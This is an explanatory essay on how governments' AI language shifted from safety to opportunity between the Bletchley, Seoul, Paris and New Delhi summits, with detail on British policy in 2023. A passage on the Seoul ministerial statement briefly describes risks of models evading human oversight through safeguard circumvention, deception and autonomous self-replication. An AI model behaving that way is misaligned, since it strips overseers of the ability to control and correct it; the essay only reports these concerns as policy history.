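# How governments moved from AI safety to AI opportunity, 2023 to 2025

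## The change in official language and four ways to explain it

Between late 2023 and early 2025, many governments changed how they talked about AI. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023). Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit in the same series, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (*Remarks*, Roll Call transcript, 2025).

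Ministers may have taken their new message from the companies that build AI, which changed their own message over roughly the same period. Three other developments could also explain the change: new leaders took office in London and Washington, a Chinese company produced a model that alarmed China's rivals, and European economies were growing slowly. Telling these causes apart requires a careful definition of what counts as a change of message.

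### Two framings

Safety framing presents AI first as a source of serious harm that governments must understand and limit, while opportunity framing presents it first as a source of growth, jobs and national strength that governments must seize. A minister might tell an audience, "These systems could help a terrorist build a weapon, so we will test them," and a minute later, "AI will bring skilled jobs back to towns that lost their factories." Most politicians who speak about AI at any length do both, so the word "safety" in a speech is not enough to show which framing it uses. That depends on which theme the speaker puts first and gives the most time.

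Even those two tests can give different results. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, had quoted a warning about human extinction shortly beforehand, yet the Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and discusses health, education, food security and clean energy before turning to risk. Both items on the signatories' joint agenda, however, concern the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories promise to build a shared body of evidence about those dangers and to write policies in each country to address them. Judged by space and commitments, the declaration uses safety framing, even though it opens with opportunity.

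### Language and policy

A government can drop the word "safety" without ending its safety work. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the country's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI for dangerous abilities, to the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That is very close to what the Bletchley signatories had called "unintended issues of control". There is still some reason to doubt Kyle's promise, because the government also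 wrote in the press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The American case is less clear. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so anyone judging by public language alone would have missed it. The federal testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials informally report to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It is still responsible for assessing new AI systems, though ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), noted that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. "Super Intelligence" is President Donald Trump's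 preferred term for AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, described the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who used the old term during a nationwide halt to flights.

An agency's name is therefore weak evidence of what the agency does, but decent evidence of what its government wants people to hear. That message is what changed between Bletchley and Paris. Laws, budgets and testing programmes are a check on whether officials meant what they said.

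### The summits

The summits show roughly when the language changed. At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, leaders put innovation and inclusion beside safety in the title of their agreement, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories. France then dropped "safety" from the name of its summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, read the new name as a turn towards AI adoption. India followed a year later with a declaration that had 91 endorsers by 24 February 2026, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

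| Date | Host | Official name | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged possible catastrophic harm and backed joint research on frontier AI safety | UK government |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | Ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" | UK government |
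| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain did not | CSIS |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | 91 countries and organisations endorsed a non-binding declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | IANS |

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety", "safe" or "risk". The Bletchley signatories had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", while the New Delhi endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" "remains important". The New Delhi wording looks like a softened copy, though the drafters may have arrived at it some other way.

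Some of the softening could come from the larger number of participants. Bletchley had at most 100 guests, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder, according to Caroli's account for CSIS. A text that ninety parties must accept will tend to lose whatever any of them dislikes. But a change in membership can't explain all of the softening. Most of the governments that had warned of catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023 endorsed a text in New Delhi in 2026 that doesn't mention risk. The embassy's list of endorsers includes the EU and all 28 countries represented at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye.

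Governments had not necessarily stopped worrying about AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, that people discussed loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but none of it reached the official outcome. It also reports that some policymakers saw the New Delhi summit as a natural progression from the one in Paris. A summit text records what governments will jointly endorse, so a single leader's speeches are a better guide to what that leader wanted to stress.

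### The companies in the room

The developers are the companies that build frontier AI, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its research arm Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All of them sent representatives to Bletchley. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these representatives and those of Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI and the French company Mistral AI discussed safety testing with a smaller group of government leaders.

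Testing gave officials and AI companies a reason to keep talking. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in late 2023, and their staff test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. At Seoul, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. The UK government described the network's members as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". In these years the institutes relied largely on developers for early access to models, so officials and company staff were in regular contact, and either group could have influenced the other.

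### Four explanations

According to the developer explanation, officials changed their message because developers had changed theirs. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, partly supports this. It describes a lively debate on long-term safety after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, which soon gave way to talk of rapid innovation and geopolitical competition. But the milestones in that history include President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Seoul summit and Vance's speech, which were largely the work of governments. The study attributes the change to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces, which leaves open whether developers or officials changed their message first. The explanation also depends on which developer officials are supposed to have followed. CSIS noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,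 called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

A simpler explanation is that elections put different people or parties in office, and they brought a different message. This fits Washington well, where Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order. It is harder to apply to Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that Labour came to power in 2024 promising to regulate the development of frontier AI, which the previous government had declined to do. Going by that promise, the change of party should have produced more talk of safety. The explanation may not apply to Brussels at all. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott counted Brussels among the capitals with new leadership and called Ursula von der Leyen the "recently installed" president of the European Commission,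 but she had held the post since 2019 and had only begun a second term.

The geopolitical explanation is that governments changed their message because they feared losing ground to rival countries, above all China. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who attended events in Paris, traced the new mood to three sources: DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost; the movement for open-source AI; and France's wish to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian technology companies. The third source involves rivalry with an ally, the United States.

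The growth explanation is that governments with weak economies turned to AI for growth. Scott wrote in an analysis for DFRLab that policymakers from around the world discussed in Paris how AI might jump-start sluggish economies. Kyle's press release is another sign of this, since its title includes a promise to "unleash growth" even though the announcement is about weapons, fraud and child abuse.

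Each explanation implies something different about when officials should have changed their message, and which of them should have changed it.

| Explanation | Timing | Leaders who stayed in office | Countries without frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Officials change after the companies do | They change too, since companies can lobby incumbents as easily as newcomers | They change late or little, unless foreign developers court them |
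| Election | Officials change soon after a handover of power | They keep their old message | They change only after a handover of their own |
| Geopolitical | Officials change after a visible advance by a rival | They change at about the same time as new leaders | They change less, having no lead to lose |
| Growth | Officials change when forecasts worsen or budgets tighten | They change where the economy is weak | They change as much as anyone, hoping to gain by using AI |

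The column on leaders who stayed in office gives the cleanest test, because comparing what the same person said in the same office at two different dates rules out a change of leader as the cause. Von der Leyen, French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi all held their posts during both the Bletchley and Paris summits. If their emphasis moved, the election explanation does not account for it, at least in its simple form. The comparison has two weaknesses. Speakers suit their words to the occasion, so a speech at a safety summit will differ from a speech to investors even if the speaker's views have not changed. An election abroad can also influence a leader who faced none at home. Trump's victory changed the calculations of every European government, so statements from before November 2024 are stronger evidence here than later ones.

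The column on countries without frontier developers does not clearly separate the growth explanation from the developer explanation. India has no company at the frontier, but American developers are eager to do business there. Nolan reported that Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to the country in the year before the summit. A change of tone in New Delhi could therefore fit either explanation. The United States is more useful for telling them apart, because its economy grew faster than Europe's in these years. If weak growth were the main cause, American officials should have changed their language least.

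Ritchie and colleagues show that British ministers were already calling their approach to AI "pro-innovation" in 2021 and 2022. The turn to safety came afterwards, so for Britain, at least, an explanation also needs to cover why ministers adopted safety framing in 2023.

It is hard to tell which explanation is right, partly because companies may follow officials. A developer that hopes to sell to a government, or to avoid its regulation, has good reason to adopt its tone. Kyle's announcement of the renamed institute also included a new agreement with Anthropic. In the announcement, Amodei spoke about better public services before he mentioned evaluating models with the institute, but the document does not show whether Anthropic chose that order or adapted to the government's emphasis. The dates of public statements are limited evidence of who influenced whom, because a company can persuade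 a minister in private months before it says anything in public.

The second explanation is that governments and American developers may have responded to the same pressure. DeepSeek gave governments a reason to fear China and developers a reason to fear losing customers. Officials and executives could then have changed their tone within weeks of each other without copying, and whoever spoke first would look like the leader. Shared wording is better evidence of copying than close timing, because two speakers under the same pressure will often choose the same theme but are much less likely to produce the same sentence.

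## Britain in 2023: from light regulation to extinction risk

Rishi Sunak became prime minister a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for the first six months his government talked about AI mainly as a way to make Britain richer. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, was warning of weak productivity growth, stagnant business investment and persistently high inflation, and that Sunak looked to technology for growth.

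### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It was a white paper, a document that usually sets out plans for legislation, but it proposed to regulate AI mostly without new laws. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, wrote that she wanted Britain to become "an AI superpower" and that laws made too early would risk placing "undue burdens on businesses". Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own fields. Ministers expected to give these regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account "when parliamentary time allows", but only if the voluntary approach fell short.

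Donelan did write about risks, including physical harm, damage to mental health and threats to national security, but her reason for dealing with them was largely commercial. She argued that people who do not trust AI will not use it, and that the country would then "miss out on many of the benefits". British ministers kept using this argument all year, even after they had moved on to much larger dangers. The argument probably made the later change of message easier, since a minister who already saw safety as a condition for growth could talk about catastrophe without giving up on growth.

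The white paper also mentions the most extreme risks, but not prominently. In a box about risk assessment, officials gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI about as capable as people at almost everything, as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks. A central team would monitor them. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government thought it "premature" to introduce specific regulation for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

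Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Clare Barclay, the head of Microsoft UK, both praised the white paper in the UK government's press release *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, whose full headline included the words "turbocharge growth". Eight weeks later DeepMind's chief executive was in Downing Street discussing existential threats. At least one developer therefore endorsed light regulation and warned of catastrophe in the same spring. Because ministers were hearing both messages from companies, it is harder to argue that they simply repeated what the companies told them.

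### Two meetings in May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a one-page joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the four men said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Press reports treated the phrase as a first for Downing Street. The government had used nearly the same words in March, but now a prime minister had put his name to them. The statement also defended the white paper as a "deliberately" agile response, so Sunak was acknowledging existential risk without abandoning light regulation.

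Accounts differ on who raised the subject, which matters a good deal for the developer explanation. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said the conversation began politely with AI's opportunities for the British economy, until Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a safety summit that Britain was planning for November. In Ritchie and colleagues' history, it was the three executives who argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, and they stressed how severe the existential risk was.

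The declaration in TIME's version, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting where Sunak is said to have asked about it. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two sources may have confused separate conversations when they spoke to a reporter a year and a half later. They could still be right that Sunak brought up the risks, but on their account he was asking the executives about a warning they had themselves chosen to sign.

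Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at a government office in Darlington. The official note, the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), is about "opportunities for growth in the industry" and Britain's position as a "science and technology superpower". They also discussed regulatory guardrails and "safe and responsible AI development", but the note does not mention existential threats. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so the prime minister's office had issued a safety message and a growth message in the same week after meetings with two executives of the same group. The meetings had different purposes, and Sunak's beliefs presumably did not change between Wednesday and Friday, so any one press release is limited evidence of his views.

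### The taskforce and the summit

The change in the government's taskforce on foundation models is a better sign that policy had really shifted. Ministers had announced the taskforce that spring with £100 million to ensure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". The aim was partly safety, but also for Britain to have powerful models of its own and use them widely. Ritchie and colleagues write that in June the government turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge. Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and had written of the race to build general intelligence that "we are not powerless to slow down". His appointment suggests that ministers wanted more than a cautious tone.

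By October Sunak was describing the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

Sunak also announced the summit in June. He said he wanted to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", which expressed both concern about danger and a bid for national standing. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, described the pitch Sunak was expected to make to President Biden that month, that Britain could offer rules less "draconian" than the EU's and stricter than anything in the United States. He doubted it would work, partly because the white paper's principles were hardly strict. ITPro Today was more cynical, reporting that Britain had struggled for relevance since leaving the EU and that people at home saw the push on AI as image-building for an unpopular prime minister with an election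 coming.

Those motives help explain why Sunak wanted a summit in Britain, but they don't explain nearly as well why it focused on catastrophic risk. A country looking for attention could have held a summit on AI and growth, as others later did.

At a technology conference in London a few weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He also announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. TIME reported that his own staff did not yet know what this meant. In later negotiations, British officials asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and the companies refused to consider handing over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request once they saw that they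 could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important than winning the argument, since they could not test the models without the companies' cooperation.

### The speech of 26 October

A week before the summit, Prime Minister Sunak quoted a warning of human extinction in a speech at the Royal Society in London, but he began *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He described an eye hospital where researchers were building a model to predict strokes and heart attacks from a picture of the eye. He said the "easy speech" would be about opportunities like that one, but the "right speech" was about the fears.

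He then listed the dangers in order of severity. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, terrorists and criminals could exploit it, and in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He quoted in full the May statement, which called on governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. But he then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act because the consequences would be so serious if it did.

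Officials had reasoned the same way in the March white paper, where they also called such risks improbable and very grave. Judging by the two texts, the government had not since come to see catastrophe as likely. But the judgment that had appeared in a box deep in a policy document was now in the middle of the prime minister's speech, and the government had started spending money on the risks.

Sunak also gave as a reason for acting that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". This is very direct evidence that developers influenced the turn towards safety, but it doesn't show whether officials later followed the companies in the other direction.

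Sunak's plan had three parts. First, Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". Second, countries at the summit would try to agree on what the risks were, and he would propose an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The third and longest part was about growth. Sunak described Britain's tax regime and its visas for entrepreneurs, then promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computing. The £100 million for safety looks modest by comparison, though no other country was spending as much.

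He said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because Britain believed in innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government had begun quoting the warning about extinction, but its policy on legislation had not changed since March, when Donelan warned against "rushing to legislate too early".

Safety and opportunity come out nearly even in the speech, judged by which theme comes first and which gets the most time. The speech still belongs with safety framing, because Sunak told his audience that its purpose was to address their fears, and his main announcements were the institute and the plans for the summit. But he tied the two themes closely together. "The future of AI is safe AI," he said, and leading on safety would bring Britain "even more of the new jobs and investment". The government's risk paper, published the same week,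 also linked them. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, officials listed dangers as large as the loss of human control, but they named as the "overarching risk" a loss of trust that would deny people AI's benefits.

### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

The governments that met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November endorsed only part of what Sunak had said the week before. Their declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Where Sunak had spoken of losing control of AI completely, it refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system to do what people want.

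The Bletchley Declaration opens with the opportunities of AI, then turns to familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, which the signatories call "critically important". They next discuss frontier AI, whose "particular safety risks" they divide into deliberate misuse and problems of control, and they single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Then they warn, in careful terms, of catastrophic harm. They state no probability, and they attribute the danger to "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models, so a government that thought current models harmless could sign without contradicting itself. They also write that the harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", which means they accept that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it.

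In the next paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories agree that governments should consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The term "pro-innovation" also appears in the title of Britain's white paper. The commitment isn't binding, but Sunak had spent the summer trying to interest other countries in the British model, and China, India and the EU had now signed a text that used its language. The next sentence says that such an approach could include "classifications and categorisations of risk", which is a fair description of the law the EU was then writing, so presumably Britain and the EU each got their own method approved.

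The Bletchley Declaration gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their most powerful systems, and its signatories "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It sets no penalties or deadlines.

The countries represented included Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The list includes China but not Russia. Hawks in Sunak's own party had opposed inviting China. Sunak's team judged that an agreement without China would mean much less, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

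On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing and agreed to cooperate on tests of new models before release. The UK government's statement of that session lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. Some reports suggested that China had refused to sign up. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives in preparing the summit, denied this a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries because the testing would be intrusive and would touch on national security, and because Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers. China had agreed to a joint report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

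Asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford called it "the sense of the countries" and said it was not a treaty.

### The closing speech

Sunak gave his closing speech on 2 November, a week after the one at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) listed four achievements, all about safety: a shared statement of the risks, the scientific report, the agreement on testing and a series of further summits. He left out tax, visas and the supercomputer, which he had mentioned at the Royal Society. By a simple count of themes, the second speech is much more about safety than the first, which suggests how much the occasion affects what a speaker says.

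Yet Sunak also dropped the most frightening material. He mentioned "losing control of AI completely" once, in a list, and did not repeat the extinction quotation. He said the summit would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", and he ended on a "legacy of hope and opportunity". This shift makes sense because he no longer had to justify holding the summit and now needed to report a success.

Sunak's position on regulation shifted slightly. At the summit's closing press conference, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be needed eventually, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws (LBC, *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, 2023).

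### What persuaded the prime minister

In October, Sunak said his reason was that developers and experts had issued warnings. Clifford gave the committee a different reason when its chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, asked him to define safety. He described how things had looked to the prime minister in the summer.

Sunak believed he was in what Clifford called "the calm before the storm". Clifford argued that companies had already released systems whose abilities surprised their makers, and that those abilities grew with the money spent on training. That spending was about to jump. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and developers would release models in 2024 that had cost between ten and a hundred times as much. In his view, nobody, including the developers, could predict what the new models would be able to do. A very broad range of people would be able to use them,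 and some of them might want to do harm.

The case rests on uncertainty and timing, and does not depend on believing that AI might wipe out humanity. Clifford mentioned handing more and more of society over to AI systems only as a further worry. If his account is right, the extinction quotation was the most striking part of Sunak's message but not the main reason for it.

It is unclear how far to trust Clifford's account. He told the committee that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, around the end of August, well after Sunak announced the summit, so he may have been reporting the prime minister's reasoning second-hand. He introduced it with "I think", and he was also defending an event he had just helped to run. But he had little to gain by leaving extinction out, since the prime minister had publicly quoted the warning about it only two weeks before.

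The two reasons overlap, because in 2023 the people who knew most about what the next models would cost and what they might do worked for the developers. An article in PoliticsHome making the case for the summit relied on Amodei, who had told the US Senate that systems expected in 2024 "could be misused on a grand scale". Even a prime minister persuaded entirely by the forecast would therefore have been acting largely on information from companies. This is a kind of influence, though different from lobbying, and any government without its own testers would have found it hard to avoid.

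Clifford also told the committee that people had often asked him why he, an investor in technology start-ups, was stressing safety rather than innovation. His answer to them was that the "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI", which was consistent with Donelan's position in March.

### Marking their own homework

Many people outside government thought the companies had too much say. At an event at the Royal Society the day before Sunak's speech, reported by Computer Weekly, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that AI could create new monopolies and that questions about who would benefit "aren't on the table at the summit". Ben Brooks of Stability AI complained that attention had narrowed to "a small basket of speculative risks", neglecting everyday ones. The Prospect trade union objected that unions had no place at the summit. The office of Kamala Harris, the US vice president,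 helped get civil society leaders invited because of concern that industry dominated the guest list, ITPro Today reported.

Brooks's complaint is a reason not to treat "the companies" as a single group, since some of the dispute over which risks counted was between businesses. Brooks worked for Stability AI, a smaller developer of generative AI, and a debate confined to frontier AI suited it less well than it suited OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

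Sunak argued that government should stop relying on companies to mark "their own homework". At the time only the developers were testing their models, and they had an incentive to "compete to build the best models, quickest". He added that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. Clifford told the committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he thought responsible, but that it could wait because it had no serious competitor. With rivals close behind, each month of testing would mean a month without customers. He also said that no private company knew enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly.

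He rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own purposes. He pointed out that "seven very large corporations" would have to open their models to inspectors, while small firms would not, and said, "If you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny." This is a decent reply to the suspicion that big companies were using safety to burden small competitors. It is a weaker reply to Neff, who objected to who would own the economy that AI produced, an issue that model testing can't settle.

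The scrutiny also depended on the companies, which still decided how much access to give officials. Clifford conceded that the testing agreement was voluntary and that developers could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He told the committee that Britain had not asked for full model weights "at this stage" because it did not need them. TIME later reported that officials had asked for them in the summer and backed down, which is hard to reconcile with his answer.

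Officials responded to the complaint about neglected everyday harms by saying that critics had exaggerated the divide. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who appeared beside Clifford, called it "massively oversold". Clifford said that the institute's researchers had opened one of the summit's sessions by demonstrating bias in a model, which gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. The MPs then asked what the government was doing about such harms in law. Mian could not say when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election.

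The committee had recommended a short AI bill, but the government left it out of the King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, the day before the hearing. The speech also omitted the modest duty on regulators that ministers had expected in March to introduce. At the end of 2023, British law regulated AI as lightly as it had in the spring. The government took its safety language seriously enough to recruit researchers and promise the institute £100 million over two years, with funding at that level until the end of the decade, but not seriously enough to require anything of developers.

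Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that "could end our way of life" and then declined to act on them. In February 2024 the government partly conceded the point, writing that it expected every country to eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable models, but it still proposed none.

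An MP asked Clifford whether the next two summits, in South Korea and France, would also be about safety or would cover AI more widely. Clifford said that the hosts would decide, but that they had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit".

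## The Seoul summit of May 2024: innovation and inclusion join safety

At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to host a small online summit with Britain about six months later. The UK government presented it as part of "international collaboration on frontier AI safety". When the two governments announced the programme in April 2024, they called the event the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "safety", and had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda.

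The organisers do not seem to have explained the new name. TechInformed suggested that they may have wanted a broader event, which fits the programme. They titled the leaders' session "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). TechInformed's other suggestion, that Britain may have wanted to avoid confusion with the AI Summit at London Tech Week, fits less well. It might explain why the organisers added "Seoul", but removing "safety" from "AI Safety Summit" would only have made the two names more alike.

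In that announcement, Donelan, still Britain's technology secretary, spoke of "the global conversation on AI safety", while Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, hoped for cooperation "on not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

On 20 May, the day before the summit, Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, published a joint newspaper article. Its headline in The Japan Times (2024), "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom", sounds like Sunak in 2023. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*, the first of the article's three principles was innovation, which included a promise not to regulate start-ups too heavily, and the second was safety.

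### The leaders' declaration and its annex

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on a video call on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and wrote that international discussions on governing AI should "encompass these priorities", which gave the hosts of later summits a text to cite if they wanted a broad agenda. They supported AI safety institutes and risk-based rules, and wanted AI to narrow digital divides, protect human rights and help meet the UN's development goals. They did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. The version published by the Australian government refers only to a "broad range of risks".

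Korean officials linked inclusivity to poorer countries. One told the Korea Herald that narrowing the AI divide with the Global South was on the agenda (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). But no African or Latin American leader signed the declaration, because the hosts had invited only the G7, Australia, Singapore and the heads of international organisations.

In the annex, the same signatories dealt only with safety research. They declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network of safety institutes. The steps "may include" exchanging tests and data sets and setting up shared technical resources, several of them only "as appropriate". The commitments are loose, and the leaders named no budget, coordinator or deadline. Even so, CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* counted the network among the summit's substantive results, because Japan, South Korea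 and Canada had by then announced their own institutes.

The leaders also affirmed in the annex that "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", much as Donelan had argued in the 2023 white paper.

### The ministerial statement

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in person on 22 May and agreed on a longer text, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. They were more specific about danger than the governments at Bletchley had been. They wrote that a model could pose "severe risks" if it could meaningfully help people outside government to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model copies and modifies itself without permission.

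The safety material remained as the agenda widened, at least at this summit. "Severe" had replaced "catastrophic", but the ministers now described the risks they feared in enough detail for someone to test for them.

The governments also discussed thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would become severe unless someone reduced them. They did not set any but planned to identify them with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit.

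In the other two parts of the statement, ministers backed the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, easier access to AI resources for small firms, and joint research with developing countries. They also encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, a subject Lee had been raising since Bletchley. Safety still came first in the statement and took up the most space, but innovation now had its own section and commitments. At Bletchley it had served mostly as an introduction.

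Donelan and Lee again described the result differently in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Donelan called it "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", while Lee said the participants had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance.

### China's absence from the list

China sent officials to the ministers' session but is not on the UK government's list of signatories to the ministerial statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed the statement, which appears to be a mistake.

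The hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. An official in Yoon's office said they had mainly considered those who attended the previous year's summit session, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. That doesn't explain why China did not sign the ministers' statement after joining the ministers. The UK government gave no reason and said it looked forward to "continued engagement".

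The Bletchley Declaration was unusual largely because China signed it. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. In Seoul, governments took up the harder question of when a model is too dangerous, but they did so without China, the country most likely to challenge American developers. China's absence probably made the planned thresholds harder to agree on and to keep, because a side that accepts a limit alone has reason to worry about falling behind.

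Relations between the United States and China were already tense. Their officials had met in Geneva earlier that month for the two countries' first high-level talks on AI, and according to Newsday (2024) the Americans complained of China's "misuse of AI" while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". But countries that don't sign are not always protesting. Brazil, which had been at Bletchley, is also missing from the ministerial list, and Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) notes that its government had mentioned a clash with a G20 event it was hosting that week.

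### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

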